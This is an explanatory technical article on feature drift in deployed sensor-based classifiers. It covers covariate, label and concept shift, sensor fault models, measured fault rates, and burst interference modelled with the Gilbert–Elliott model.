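# Feature drift in deployed classifiers: how real sensor data change and how this differs from worst-case corruption

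## What a deployed classifier assumes about its inputs

A classifier takes in a list of measurements and outputs a label, such as "ammonia" or "acetone", "walking" or "sitting". Feature drift is a change over time in the distribution of those measurements once the classifier is in use. Many of the measurements come from sensors, which age, collect dirt, pick up interference and break, and their replacements behave a little differently. A classifier that passed its tests can therefore begin to make mistakes even though nobody has changed it.

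Research on robust classifiers often studies another kind of change, called worst-case corruption. This is the change to the inputs that harms a given classifier most within a stated limit. The limit, called the perturbation budget, restricts how large a change may be, regardless of how often such a change occurs.

### Features, labels and independent draws

A feature is one number in the classifier's input, either a sensor reading or a quantity computed from readings. The label is the class the classifier has to predict. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a chemical plant, where the features are the sensor readings at a particular time and the label is the true quality of the product at that moment, such as "good". *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (2026) describes a widely used dataset in which 16 chemical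 sensors were exposed to six gases at various concentrations. Each of its 13,910 measurements consists of 128 features and a label naming the gas.

In training, a learning algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs agree with the known labels of a set of examples. In testing, the developer runs it on other labelled examples and counts the mistakes. The count is an estimate of what Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, write as the risk, the average loss over all cases that might turn up:

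R = ∫ L(y, f(x)) p(x, y) dx dy

Here f(x) is the classifier's output for features x, and the loss L is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so R is the probability of a mistake. The density p(x, y) describes how often each combination of features and label occurs. A test estimates R for the p that produced the test examples. If p is different in the field, the test does not estimate R there, and a frozen classifier, one that nobody updates after deployment, cannot adapt to the new p.

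Using a test score to predict field performance assumes that all cases, past and future, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) draws. "Identically distributed" means that one distribution D produces every case. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *One or two things we know about concept drift*, relax this by giving each moment t its own distribution D_t, and they define drift as a difference in D_t between moments at which data can arrive. They prove that drift occurs exactly when the data and the time of observation are statistically dependent. If someone can guess the date of a reading from the reading itself better than chance, the data drift. The definition applies to the process that generates the data rather than to a particular sample, because otherwise two samples taken from the same source over the same period at different rates could lead to different conclusions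 about whether drift had occurred.

Independence is a separate assumption, and sensor data usually violate it even without drift, because each reading resembles the one before it. This makes the test score less certain, since consecutive readings can be much weaker evidence than the same number of scattered ones. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports a running estimate of a frozen classifier's error on Elec2, a stream of electricity-market records. The variance of the estimate was 9.0 times what independent records would have given, so a nominal 99 records provided only as much evidence as about 11 independent ones. Some of that factor may come from real drift, which the calculation does not separate out, and the corresponding factor on a stream of airline records was only 1.04.

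### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write X for the features and Y for the label. Their joint distribution P(X,Y) splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

The vertical bar means "given". P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the input. P(Y) is how common each class is, and P(X|Y) is how often each input occurs within each class. The usual names for types of drift are based on which of these factors changes.

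Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate it with a single feature whose values cluster around −2 and 2 in training and around −1 and 1 in use, while the curve giving the label's probability at each value stays the same. A classifier that had learned the whole curve correctly would need no change, though it would make more mistakes because more cases fall near the ambiguous middle. Real classifiers learn the curve well only where they had training data, which causes further errors.

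Under label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose that a certain vibration value is 20 times as common in faulty machines as in sound ones. A machine with that value has a 17% chance of being faulty if 1% of all machines are faulty, and a 69% chance if 10% are. P(Y|X) has changed, even though faulty machines vibrate as before. When the new class frequencies are known, it is easy to correct for the shift by replacing the old P(Y) with the new one in Bayes' rule, as Storkey explains in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009).

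Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, when a factory tightens its standard, a part with the same measurements as last month's good parts can now count as defective. Gama and colleagues call this "real" drift, whether or not P(X) also changes, and call a change in P(X) "virtual" drift. On this broad definition, concept shift overlaps with label shift, as the vibration example shows. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define the terms more narrowly. They reserve covariate shift for problems in which the features cause the label, and label shift (which they call prior probability shift) for problems in which the label causes the features. When the features cause the label, they count a change in P(Y|X) as concept shift only if P(X) stays the same. They do not name the case where both change. They thought such shifts were rare and in 2012 described them as "so hard that we currently consider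 them impossible to solve", but an ageing sensor usually produces them.

### The true quantity and the reading

To see why, it helps to add a third variable. Let Z be the true quantity, the physical state that the sensor is meant to report, and keep X for the reading it gives. Storkey's chapter sets the problem up in this way. The label depends on an unseen true value, the observer sees only some function of it, and the function can change between training and use. The label's dependence on the true value then stays fixed while its dependence on the reading changes. (The printed figure caption uses the same symbol for both, evidently a slip.)

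Take a thermometer on a motor, and let the label be "overheated" whenever the true temperature is above 80 °C. At first the thermometer is exact, so a reading of 82 means an overheated motor. Then it acquires an offset, a constant added to every reading, of 3 degrees. The physics of the motor has not changed, and P(Y|Z) is what it was. But a reading of 82 now comes from a motor at 79 degrees, which is not overheated, and the probability of "overheated" given a reading of 82 has dropped from 1 to 0. In general, for an offset b and a sensor without noise,

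P(Y | X = x) = P(Y | Z = x − b)

so the whole curve that links reading to label slides sideways by b. The distribution of readings slides with it. A frozen classifier with its threshold at 80 raises a false alarm for every motor between 77 and 80 degrees.

Noise makes the algebra longer without changing the conclusion. If the reading carries no information about the label beyond what it reveals about Z, then

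P(Y | X = x) = Σ_z P(Y | Z = z) P(Z = z | X = x)

and any change in how the sensor turns Z into X will, as a rule, alter the probabilities of the true values behind a given reading. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, reach a matching result for whole networks of causes. When the mechanism behind some variable other than the label changes, the distribution of the label given all its direct causes stays as it was, while its distribution given other variables may change. Temperature is a cause of overheating, and the thermometer reading is not.

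Sensor drift is often not pure covariate shift, but there are two exceptions. The first is when the classes lie far apart. If healthy motors run at 40 degrees and failing ones at 120, an offset of 3 leaves every reading on the same side of any sensible threshold, so treating the drift as covariate shift does no harm. The second is when the labels are derived from the sensor data. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) contrasts a biopsy diagnosis, which reflects the disease itself, with a tumour outline that a radiologist draws from the scan. The outline is a consequence of the image, so P(Y|X) can stay the same when the scanner changes, but the classifier learns to copy the radiologist's practice rather than the underlying anatomy. Similarly, if software logged "overheated" whenever the thermometer read above 80, a classifier scored against that log would look faultless however wrong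 the thermometer became.

Much of the literature nevertheless classifies sensor changes as covariate shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanner differences as a common source of covariate shift, which by definition leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a change of measuring system as a change in the map from unseen anatomy to image, and also names different scanners as a common cause of covariate shift. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) develops a theory in which P(Y|X) stays constant over time, explicitly excluding concept shift. Its main field test uses gas-sensor records in ten chronological batches. The gas labels in those records come from the experiment rather than the sensors, so one would expect sensor ageing to change P(Y|X) wherever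 two gases produce similar response patterns. This does not invalidate the measured results, but it means that calling the drift covariate is an assumption about the data rather than an observation.

The name matters because it affects which remedy people try. A standard correction for covariate shift gives more weight to training examples whose inputs have become common. This cannot work in the motor example, because every old training example with a reading of 82 is labelled "overheated", whatever its weight. Subtracting 3 from each reading fixes the problem. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "measurement shift" for cases in which restoring the original features is enough to restore performance, without changing the final classifying step.

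*Causality matters in medical imaging* calls this change "acquisition shift", a change in P(X|Z), and distinguishes it from "population shift", a change in P(Z). Both can occur at once, as when a model trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients is used in ordinary clinics, where the scanners are weaker and the patients are younger.

Definitions of sensor drift differ on whether they separate changes in the sensor's response from changes in the gases it measures. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) describes drift as a deviation of later batches' feature distributions from those of the first batch. Taken literally, that would include a batch that differed only in containing more ammonia. *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* defines drift more strictly, as a change in the distribution of the sensor's response, relative to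 a stable reference period, after controlling for the recorded gas and concentration. Gas and concentration serve as proxies for Z, so this is close to a change in P(X|Z), but it does not separate the effects of unrecorded background conditions from those of sensor ageing.

### How drift unfolds in time

Sudden drift is an abrupt change from one distribution to another. Gama and colleagues give the example of a plant replacing a sensor with one that is calibrated differently, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) adds the example of equipment failing quickly.

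Gradual drift takes longer, and the word covers two quite different processes. In one, the distribution itself moves smoothly, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In the other, the old and new distributions alternate, and the new one turns up more and more often:

D_t = (1 − w_t) D_old + w_t D_new, with w_t rising from 0 to 1

Suppose the thermometer is halfway to its 3-degree offset. With smooth wear, every reading is 1.5 degrees too high. With a loose contact, half the readings are correct and half are 3 degrees too high. The average error is the same, but subtracting 1.5 degrees from every reading fully corrects for the wear and leaves every reading from the loose contact off by 1.5 degrees.

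Many authors call the smooth process "incremental" and use "gradual" for the mixture of two distributions. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) follows this usage, but its 2024 journal version uses "incremental" when samples come from both distributions. Anyone comparing studies therefore has to check how each one describes the drift instead of relying on the term.

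Recurring drift brings back an earlier distribution, for instance with the seasons or between weekdays and weekends. *When to Retrain* (2026) simulates it as a switch between two states every 1,000 steps, though real recurrences are rarely so regular. The paper also simulates a single abrupt change and a gradual transition over 1,000 steps.

Intermittent change comes in bursts at irregular times. For example, a nearby radio transmitter corrupts a few seconds of readings, or a connection drops and returns. Gama and colleagues warn against confusing drift with an outlier, a one-off deviation that requires no adaptation, and a single burst looks much like an outlier. Repeated bursts are harder to categorize. If they occur at the same average rate during training and use, the distribution is the same at every moment and there is, strictly speaking, no drift. However, the readings are not independent,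 because those within a burst go wrong together. If the bursts begin only after deployment, the distribution has also changed.

### Two meanings of "feature drift"

From here on, feature drift means a change over time in the distribution of the features that a deployed classifier receives. The term has an older meaning in research on data streams, where examples arrive one after another without end. In *A Survey on Feature Drift Adaptation*, Barddal, Gomes and colleagues (2016) say that feature drift occurs when a feature becomes, or ceases to be, relevant to the label. A feature is relevant if adding it to some set of other features, possibly empty, changes the probabilities of the labels.

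Barddal and colleagues give the example of a collection of 9,324 e-mails with 39,917 features, each recording whether a particular word is present. Around the 1,500th e-mail, the words "directed" and "info" gradually swap importance for recognising spam. They note that such a change can happen with or without a change in P(X). The words might stay as frequent as before while their relationship to spam changes.

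A thermometer with a 3-degree offset is the opposite case. The distribution of its readings has shifted, but the readings are just as informative about overheating to anyone who knows the offset. A thermometer stuck at 25 degrees drifts in both senses, because the distribution of its readings collapses to a single value and the readings no longer provide any information about the motor.

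## Identifying the faults of a sensor: offset, gain, drift, noise and stuck readings

A thermometer that reads 3 degrees high and one stuck at 25 degrees need different repairs, but the same short equation describes both. Attarha and Förster (2024), in *Sensing the Unknowns*, use it to simulate faulty sensors. In the notation of the motor example it is

x = b + g·z + e

where z is the true quantity, x the reading and b the offset. The gain g multiplies the true quantity, and the noise e is a random number that changes from one reading to the next and averages zero. A perfect sensor has b = 0, g = 1 and e = 0, and a sound one comes close.

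### Six faults from one equation

Changing b while g stays at 1 produces an offset, which makes every reading wrong by the same amount. Changing g instead produces a gain error of (g − 1)z. This error grows with the true quantity z, so a thermometer that is right at 0 °C can be badly wrong at 100 °C.

If b grows steadily, the result is a slow ramp. Attarha and Förster model it as

b(t) = B (t − t₀) / T

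so that the ramp starts at time t₀ and reaches size B after a further time T. Papers on sensor faults often reserve the word "drift" for this ramp. Sensor drift in the wider sense also includes slow changes in g, and it need not follow a straight line. An offset and a ramp can be the same fault at different stages. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), which simulates faulty accelerometers, points out that a constant offset may be left over from earlier drift. Someone with a week of readings may see an offset where a year of readings would show a ramp.

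A loss of precision leaves the offset b and gain g unchanged but increases the spread of the noise e. The readings are still right on average, but each one is less reliable. A stuck sensor has g = 0 and e = 0, so its reading x stays at b even when the true quantity changes.

A spike is a very large disturbance to one reading or a few. The accelerometer benchmark includes spikes from a cable that comes loose and immediately reconnects. Attarha and Förster describe spikes as unpredictable, but Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, describe them as occurring at regular intervals. The difference matters when reusing simulated spikes, because a classifier can learn to ignore a regular disturbance more easily than an irregular one.

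### Faults outside the equation

The equation applies only if the sensor responds linearly, its output does not depend on past inputs, and it reacts to only one quantity. Jombo and colleagues describe faults that violate each of these conditions.

Clipping, which they call saturation, happens when the true quantity goes beyond the range that the sensor can report. Readings are correct up to the limit and then stay at it. With hysteresis, the reading depends on past values of the true quantity as well as the present one, so a rising temperature and a falling one give different readings at the same point. The third fault is sensitivity to a second quantity, or crosstalk. It adds a term to the equation:

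x = b + g·z + c·w + e

Here w is the other quantity and c is the sensor's sensitivity to it. If nobody records w, the extra term looks like an offset that comes and goes for no apparent reason.

Readings can also have the right values at the wrong times. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) simulate this in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* by stretching or compressing part of a recording. This distortion would barely affect a classifier that uses single readings, but one that relies on the order or speed of events could fail.

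### One thermometer, nine faults

Take the motor thermometer again, with an alarm that sounds when the reading exceeds 80 °C.

| Fault | Setting | Reading at 40 °C | Reading at 79 °C | Reading at 85 °C | Effect on the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | b = 0, g = 1 | 40 | 79 | 85 | Correct |
| Offset | b = 3 | 43 | 82 | 88 | False alarms between 77 and 80 °C |
| Gain error | g = 0.9 | 36 | 71.1 | 76.5 | Silent until 88.9 °C |
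| Slow ramp | 0.01 °C a day, day 200 | 42 | 81 | 87 | False alarms between 78 and 80 °C, in a range that widens daily |
| Loss of precision | e has a standard deviation of 3 °C | 40 ± 3 | 79 ± 3 | 85 ± 3 | False alarm 37% of the time at 79 °C, silent 5% of the time at 85 °C |
| Stuck | g = 0, b = 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | Never sounds |
| Spike | +60 °C for one reading | 100 | 139 | 145 | One false alarm on a cool motor |
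| Clipping | Highest reading 78 °C | 40 | 78 | 78 | Never sounds |
| Hysteresis | Lags by 2 °C | 38 warming, 42 cooling | 77 warming, 81 cooling | 83 warming, 87 cooling | Starts late, at 82 °C, and stops late, at 78 °C |
| Second quantity | 0.2 °C for each degree the room is above 20 °C; room at 35 °C | 43 | 82 | 88 | Same as the offset, until the room cools |

The clipped thermometer's fault is the easiest to miss. It can never trigger the alarm, but a test on healthy motors would not reveal this because the thermometer gives perfect readings on every healthy motor below 78 °C.

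An offset and a gain error can produce the same reading at a single temperature. With the motor at 60 °C, an offset of 3 °C and a gain of 1.05 both give a reading of 63 °C. At 40 °C, they give 43 °C and 42 °C. An engineer therefore needs reference measurements at no fewer than two temperatures to tell the two faults apart, and must repeat them later to detect drift.

The equation also gives the effect of each fault on the distribution of readings. If the noise is independent of the true temperature, then

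mean(X) = b + g·mean(Z)

var(X) = g²·var(Z) + var(e)

Suppose that the motors average 60 °C with a standard deviation of 10 °C. The offset of 3 raises the average reading to 63 °C and does not change the standard deviation. The gain of 0.9 lowers the average to 54 °C and the standard deviation to 9 °C. The loss of precision leaves the average at 60 °C and raises the standard deviation only to 10.4 °C, but it causes a false alarm more than a third of the time on a motor at 79 °C. A fault can therefore do a classifier a lot of harm while barely changing the overall distribution of readings.

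The distribution of readings cannot identify a fault by itself. If a lighter workload cooled the motors to an average of 54 °C, with a standard deviation of 9 °C, the readings would have the same mean and standard deviation as under the gain error. In a long field test of cheap carbon dioxide sensors, Yang, Bohlin and Oechtering found that ignoring changes in the surroundings could significantly distort the estimate of sensor drift and lead to wrong calibration (*Environmental Variation or Instrumental Drift?*, 2024).

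Many classifiers use features computed from several readings, and computing them can remove a sensor fault or preserve it. The difference between two successive readings cancels a constant offset but keeps the gain error. The ratio of two readings cancels the gain error if the offset is zero. The standard deviation of the readings over a minute is unaffected by a constant offset, scales with the gain, and rises when the sensor becomes noisier. The same faulty accelerometer can therefore badly degrade one classifier and have no effect on another that uses different features.

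### Physical causes in three sensors

Attarha and Förster trace these faults to their origins in three cheap sensors that are common in air monitoring.

The first measures carbon dioxide with infrared light. A lamp shines through a small chamber of air onto a detector, and the gas absorbs part of the light, so less light at the detector means more gas. In the idealised law of absorption, the light that arrives is

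I = I₀ exp(−k L c)

where I₀ is the lamp's output, L the length of the light path, c the concentration of the gas and k a constant. The sensor solves this for c, using the values of I₀ and L from when it was new. If the lamp has since faded to a fraction d of its old output and nothing compensates for this, the sensor reports

c − ln(d) / (k L)

The second term is positive and does not depend on c, so a dimmer lamp produces an offset. If 1,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide absorb 10% of the light, a 1% loss of lamp output adds about 95 parts per million to every reading. As the lamp keeps fading, the offset grows and produces a ramp in the readings. *Statistical Study of Sensor Data and Investigation of ML-based Calibration Algorithms* (2025), based on a low-cost sensor module at Cape Point, South Africa, names the ageing lamp as a cause of drift.

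Heat can cause a gain error by expanding the chamber, which changes L and so scales the reading. Water vapour also absorbs some of the light, and the sensor registers this absorption as carbon dioxide, so humidity is the second quantity w. Real sensors depart from the idealised law, and Attarha and Förster list several possible faults for most causes. A failing lamp, for example, can cause an offset, a gain error, a ramp or a stuck reading.

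The humidity sensor is a capacitor with a polymer film between its plates. The film absorbs water from the air, which changes how much charge the capacitor can hold. Dust, oil or chemicals can fill the spaces in the film that water would occupy. This especially affects readings in very damp or very dry air, and may cause an offset, a ramp or a stuck reading. Age and heat damage the polymer and can also change the gain. Even an undamaged sensor responds only weakly to changes in humidity when the air is extremely dry. Its gain therefore varies with the true humidity and cannot be represented by a single g.

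A thermistor is a resistor whose resistance falls as it warms. A standard formula for it is

R = R₀ exp[β (1/T − 1/T₀)]

with temperatures in kelvins, R₀ the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and β a constant of the material, often near 4,000. Long exposure to heat, or repeated heating and cooling, can change the resistance permanently. If R₀ rises by 10% and the electronics still use the old value, the thermometer reads about 2 degrees low at 25 °C and about 3 degrees low at 80 °C. A single physical change has produced an error with both an offset and a gain component. The current that measures the resistance also warms the thermistor slightly, which adds another error, especially when the temperature is changing quickly.

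### Classifying by appearance or by cause

*Sensor Network Data Fault Types*, by Ni, Ramanathan and colleagues, draws on real deployments to classify sensor faults in two ways. The "data-centric" classification groups faults by how the readings look: isolated outliers, spikes, stuck values or excessive noise. The other groups them by what went wrong in the system, such as poor calibration, a loose connection, a low battery or surroundings beyond the sensor's range. The two classifications do not match one to one. A low battery can cause noise, spikes or a stuck reading, and a broken wire or clipping can also cause a stuck reading.

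Windmann and colleagues argue that faults with different causes, in different sensors, look similar in the recorded data, so common rules based on that appearance can simulate them all. In their benchmark, an added offset reaches 0.75 standard deviations of the feature, the gain falls as low as 0.25, and spikes reach 7.5 standard deviations. They chose these limits to make datasets comparable and did not estimate them from faults in the field. They also tested forecasting rather than classification. The limits are useful as stress levels but cannot be used to estimate how probable such faults are.

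A fault's cause matters more than its symptom for predicting what will fail together and for how long. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies the faults of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. It maps each fault to the part it affects and to its visible symptom. The 94 routines in the accompanying software reproduce symptoms rather than the physics behind them. This is sensible because a developer can simulate noise without knowing whether a battery or a cable caused it, but needs to know the cause to decide whether one sensor or every sensor should become noisy at once.

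### How often faults occur

In *Sensor Faults*, Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan counted three types of fault in four sensor networks, defining each by how the readings look: a sharp jump between two successive readings, a longer period of increased noise, and a long run of one constant value that is far too high or too low. These correspond roughly to spikes, loss of precision and stuck readings.

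Fault rates differed greatly between deployments. At 64 outdoor weather stations that recorded the temperature every 30 seconds for six months, spikes affected about 0.01% of the readings. Some stations had no spikes, and the worst had just over 0.07%. Sharma and colleagues found no noise or constant faults in these data. In a research laboratory in Berkeley, noise and constant faults affected 20–25% of the temperature readings from 54 sensors over about five weeks, but the whole record contained only six spikes.

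In a three-month deployment on Great Duck Island, spikes were again the main fault, affecting about one in 2,000 readings from the light sensors. Only two of the 15 nodes studied had a period of increased noise, each about 100 readings long. In the last network, nine buoys measured chlorophyll in a lake for a little over 24 hours. A fault in the circuit board that converted the sensor's voltage to a number affected four buoys. It corrupted 35% of the readings from the worst one, which began to report four to five times the actual concentration.

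The paper's introduction gives a fault rate of close to 20% for a three-month dataset, but the detailed results show that rate in the five-week laboratory record. Faults in the three-month island record were rare.

An average fault rate can also misrepresent the data a classifier will receive. The faulty readings in the laboratory came in the last few days of the record, when the batteries could no longer supply enough voltage, and they affected all the sensors at about the same time. A classifier using those sensors would have had weeks of mostly good data followed by days of mostly useless data. The simultaneous failure also ruled out one of the detection methods, which compares each sensor with its neighbours and relies on their faults being unrelated.

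These rates leave out calibration errors, because the methods detect departures from a sensor's normal pattern and a badly calibrated sensor can have a perfectly normal pattern. An outdoor thermometer that reads 3 degrees high still shows warm afternoons and cool nights. The algebra makes the problem plain. One rule looks for an excessive change between successive readings:

x₂ − x₁ = g (z₂ − z₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

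A constant offset cancels out in the difference between successive readings. A gain of 0.9 makes every change 10% smaller, so no threshold for excessive change will catch it. A steady drift of 0.01 °C a day adds less than four millionths of a degree between readings 30 seconds apart. The rule for noise uses the standard deviation over a short period, which an offset also leaves unchanged.

The other methods do little better. Those that learn the normal pattern from a sensor's own past treat an offset that was there from the start as normal. Comparing a sensor with its neighbours is more promising, and Sharma and colleagues suggest extending the comparison to several neighbours to detect calibration errors. But they say it is still an open problem to detect these errors without true values or a model of the expected readings. They also had no reference measurements for the weather stations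 and identified faulty readings by visual inspection and simple rules. The 0.01% is therefore best read as the share of readings that looked wrong, and the share that was off by a degree or two could be far higher.

The wider literature also does not establish how common each fault is. Teh, Kempa-Liehr and Wang (2020), in *Sensor data quality*, reviewed 57 papers and found that they dealt mostly with missing data, outliers, offsets and drift, but this reflects what researchers choose to study. Teh and colleagues add that the proposed remedies cannot be compared directly, because the papers evaluate them differently and often on private data.

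### When several faults occur together

Researchers usually simulate one fault at a time. Attarha and Förster tested whether this prepares a fault detector for real sensors. Their detector is a classifier that labels sensor data as normal or faulty.

The researchers first made real sensors fail. They heated one of three carbon dioxide sensors to age it faster and recorded data every 12 minutes for ten days. In three other experiments, they compared temperature and humidity sensors in good condition with ones that were old, had been heated or had become covered in soil and debris over four days. They labelled the data using the accuracy stated on the sensors' data sheets, which was ±50 parts per million for carbon dioxide, ±2 degrees for temperature and ±5% for humidity.

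To make training data, they added simulated faults to normal readings: an offset, a gain error, noise, a ramp, or one of several combinations. For comparison, they also trained a detector on real faulty readings. They then tested all the detectors on real data. The results below are the percentages of correct labels from a support vector machine, a standard classifier that draws a boundary between two classes.

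| Faults in the training data | Humidity, degraded sensor | Humidity, contaminated sensor | Temperature, old sensor | Carbon dioxide, heated sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 61.3 | 44.1 | 61.9 | 50.1 |
| Ramp | 61.3 | 44.1 | 61.9 | 62.8 |
| Offset | 70.5 | 79.3 | 38.6 | 81.3 |
| Gain error | 79.3 | 77.9 | 61.4 | 87.6 |
| Offset and gain error | 74.4 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 88.3 |
| Offset, gain error and noise | 84.4 | 83.4 | 65.7 | 88.6 |
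| Real faults | 85.3 | 84.8 | 63.1 | 88.9 |

Simulating offset, gain error and noise together worked better than any other simulation in three of the tests, and tied with offset plus noise in the temperature test. The combination either beat training on real faults or came within two percentage points of it. Attarha and Förster conclude that simulations should include all three, since one cause, such as contamination, can produce several faults at once. The thermistor calculation supports this.

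Noise alone was useless as training data. The published scores imply that the detector trained on it put every reading in the same class in all four tests, so its accuracy equals the share of that class in the test data. The temperature test is weak evidence for any of the simulations, because putting every reading in one class would have scored 61.9% and the best support vector machine scored only 65.7%.

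Two further points weaken the case for the combination. Attarha and Förster tried different fault sizes and reported the best result for each type of fault, so a simulation with three adjustable sizes had more chances to fit the test data than a simulation with one. Even so, the combination beat the best single fault by only one to five points. The combination also never came first when they trained a neural network. Gain error plus noise did best on both humidity tests, and a simple ramp did best on carbon dioxide, with 83.1% against 63.3% for the combination. The network's figures are hard to interpret, though. On the degraded humidity sensor, for example, its highest reported accuracy is 86.4%, but two other scores reported for the same run imply about 61%.

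A small experiment with wearable sensors also suggests that combined faults are worse than single ones. In *Stability of Differential Stochastic Variational Inequalities with History-Dependent Responses and Transfer Learning*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) classified simulated elderly people as healthy, weak or ill from smartwatch, shoe-insole and medical-record data. They then added different kinds of noise to one person's watch and insole features. Accuracy was 97.3% without added noise. At the highest noise level, accuracy fell to 96.2% with drift, the largest loss from any single kind of noise, and to 96.5% with random noise added to each value. It fell to 91.1% with a mixture that matched the kind of noise to the kind of feature, more than twice the sum of the losses from the single kinds.

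The experiment simulated only one user, so it cannot establish a general ranking of faults. The noise types also had different scales, so drift may have done more or less damage than it would have at equal strength. Chen and colleagues added noise to both the reference data and the test data, whereas a frozen classifier is trained on clean readings and receives faulty ones only later.

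## Identifying interference and missing readings that come and go

A thermometer with a loose contact may be wrong for two seconds, right for an hour and then silent for a minute, while one with an offset is wrong all day. The effect of intermittent interference on a classifier depends on both the share of bad readings and their timing, because good readings can make up for bad ones only if they are close in time.

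### Bursts in wearables, radio links and car radar

Many worn sensors send their readings over Bluetooth, which shares a radio band with Wi-Fi. Perez-Serrano, Özer and colleagues (2026), in *Connected but Late*, tested a heart-monitoring chest strap and a medical wristband in a chamber shielded from outside signals. Bluetooth hops between channels to avoid busy ones, and when it was free to do this, heavy Wi-Fi traffic had no measurable effect. They then forced the link to stay on the channels that Wi-Fi was using, a harsher condition than any they observed in practice. In ten such runs at 75% Wi-Fi load, the strap never lost its connection, but 29% of its heart readings were more than a second old on arrival in the median run, and 98% were in the worst. The wristband disconnected in every run at that load and delivered about 6% of its usual data.

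In a hospital gym with ordinary Wi-Fi, 67 of 72 runs went about as well as in the quiet chamber. The other five, all with restricted hopping, took place during or after a single surge in Wi-Fi traffic. In one of these runs, the wristband disconnected four times and again delivered only 6% of its data.

The same disturbance affected two kinds of data from the strap differently. Heart readings waited in a queue and arrived up to 11 seconds late. Once the backlog exceeded about six seconds, the strap began to discard accelerometer readings in blocks of 36. A classifier that combines the two would receive delayed heart readings and movement data with gaps.

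Bluetooth resends a packet until the receiver confirms it, so losses become delays, but other links lose the data. *LoRaIN* (2025) reports that a long-range, low-power network inside a building received about 82.5% of packets, even with only three transmitters.

Gaps can be much longer in everyday use. *Evaluating Deep Multivariate Imputation Models on Wearable Device Data* (Goodman, Nzoyem and colleagues, 2026) measured every run of missing minutes in one person's smartwatch data.

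| Feature | Number of gaps | Median length (minutes) | 90th percentile (minutes) | Longest (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 37 | 56 | 212 | 236 |
| Heart rate | 162 | 25 | 155 | 1,492 |
| Breathing rate | 5,368 | 2 | 7 | 1,496 |
| Blood oxygen | 12,928 | 1 | 3 | 4,389 |

The longest quarter of gaps accounted for 61–89% of the missing minutes, depending on the feature.

Movement can disturb a worn sensor even after the movement stops. *Feasibility of Embedded Photoplethysmography Sensing in Short-Duration Tactile Interactions With Pocket-Sized Robots* (2026) describes an optical pulse sensor that needs time to resettle against the skin after movement. Its software discards readings taken during fast movement and treats the readings that follow as possibly unreliable.

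Radars in different cars use the same frequencies and can mistake one another's signals for echoes. A radar sends short signals called chirps, grouped into frames. *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies* (Miccoli, Todisco and colleagues, 2026) simulates this interference, counting a frame as lost when at least 20% of its chirps are corrupted and declaring a failure after three lost frames in a row. The simulated front radar sends 2,000 chirps per frame, so a frame is lost when 400 are corrupted. If each chirp had an independent 10% chance of corruption, a frame would have about 200 corrupted chirps, with a standard deviation of about 13, and would practically never reach 400. However, two radars that settle on the same frequency can corrupt long runs of each other's chirps.

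Longman, Mardiks and colleagues (2026), in *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources*, consider interference manageable today because relatively few vehicles have radar. In their simulations, the probability of detecting a target stayed above 95% in light traffic but fell below 20% in the worst cases, when traffic was heavier and most vehicles had radar. Medium traffic was worse than dense traffic, where other vehicles blocked many of the interfering signals. In experiments with up to 30 interfering radars, measurements matched the simulation to within about 1.5 decibels.

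### The Gilbert–Elliott model

The standard model of bursts began as a description of noise on telephone lines (Krishnamachari and Gutierrez, 2026, *From Gaussian Fading to Gilbert-Elliott*). In this model, a link is either good or bad. Before each new reading, a good link turns bad with probability p, and a bad link recovers with probability r. In the simplest version, every reading arrives when the link is good and none when it is bad.

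A burst ends with probability r at each step, so it lasts B = 1/r readings on average. Good periods last 1/p readings on average. The long-run share of lost readings is therefore

L = (1/r) / (1/p + 1/r) = p / (p + r)

To simulate a given loss rate L and average burst length B, one solves for the two probabilities:

r = 1/B and p = L·r / (1 − L)

The parameter p is easy to confuse with the loss rate L. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) describes a network emulator that used its loss-rate setting as p. With that setting at 1% and r at 35%, the expected loss rate was 2.78%. A loss rate of 1% would have required p = 0.35%.

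Suppose that a sensor loses 5% of its readings in bursts that last 20 readings on average. Then r = 0.05 and p ≈ 0.0026, so a typical cycle has 380 good readings and 20 lost ones. The chance of losing ten given successive readings depends heavily on whether the losses are independent:

Independent losses: 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

Bursts: L(1 − r)⁹ = 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 3%

In the second line, the first reading has a 5% chance of being lost, and the burst must then continue through the next nine. At one reading per second and the same 5% loss rate, a run of ten or more losses would occur about every ten minutes if losses come in bursts, but less than once in 300,000 years if they are independent.

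### Longer bursts and larger errors

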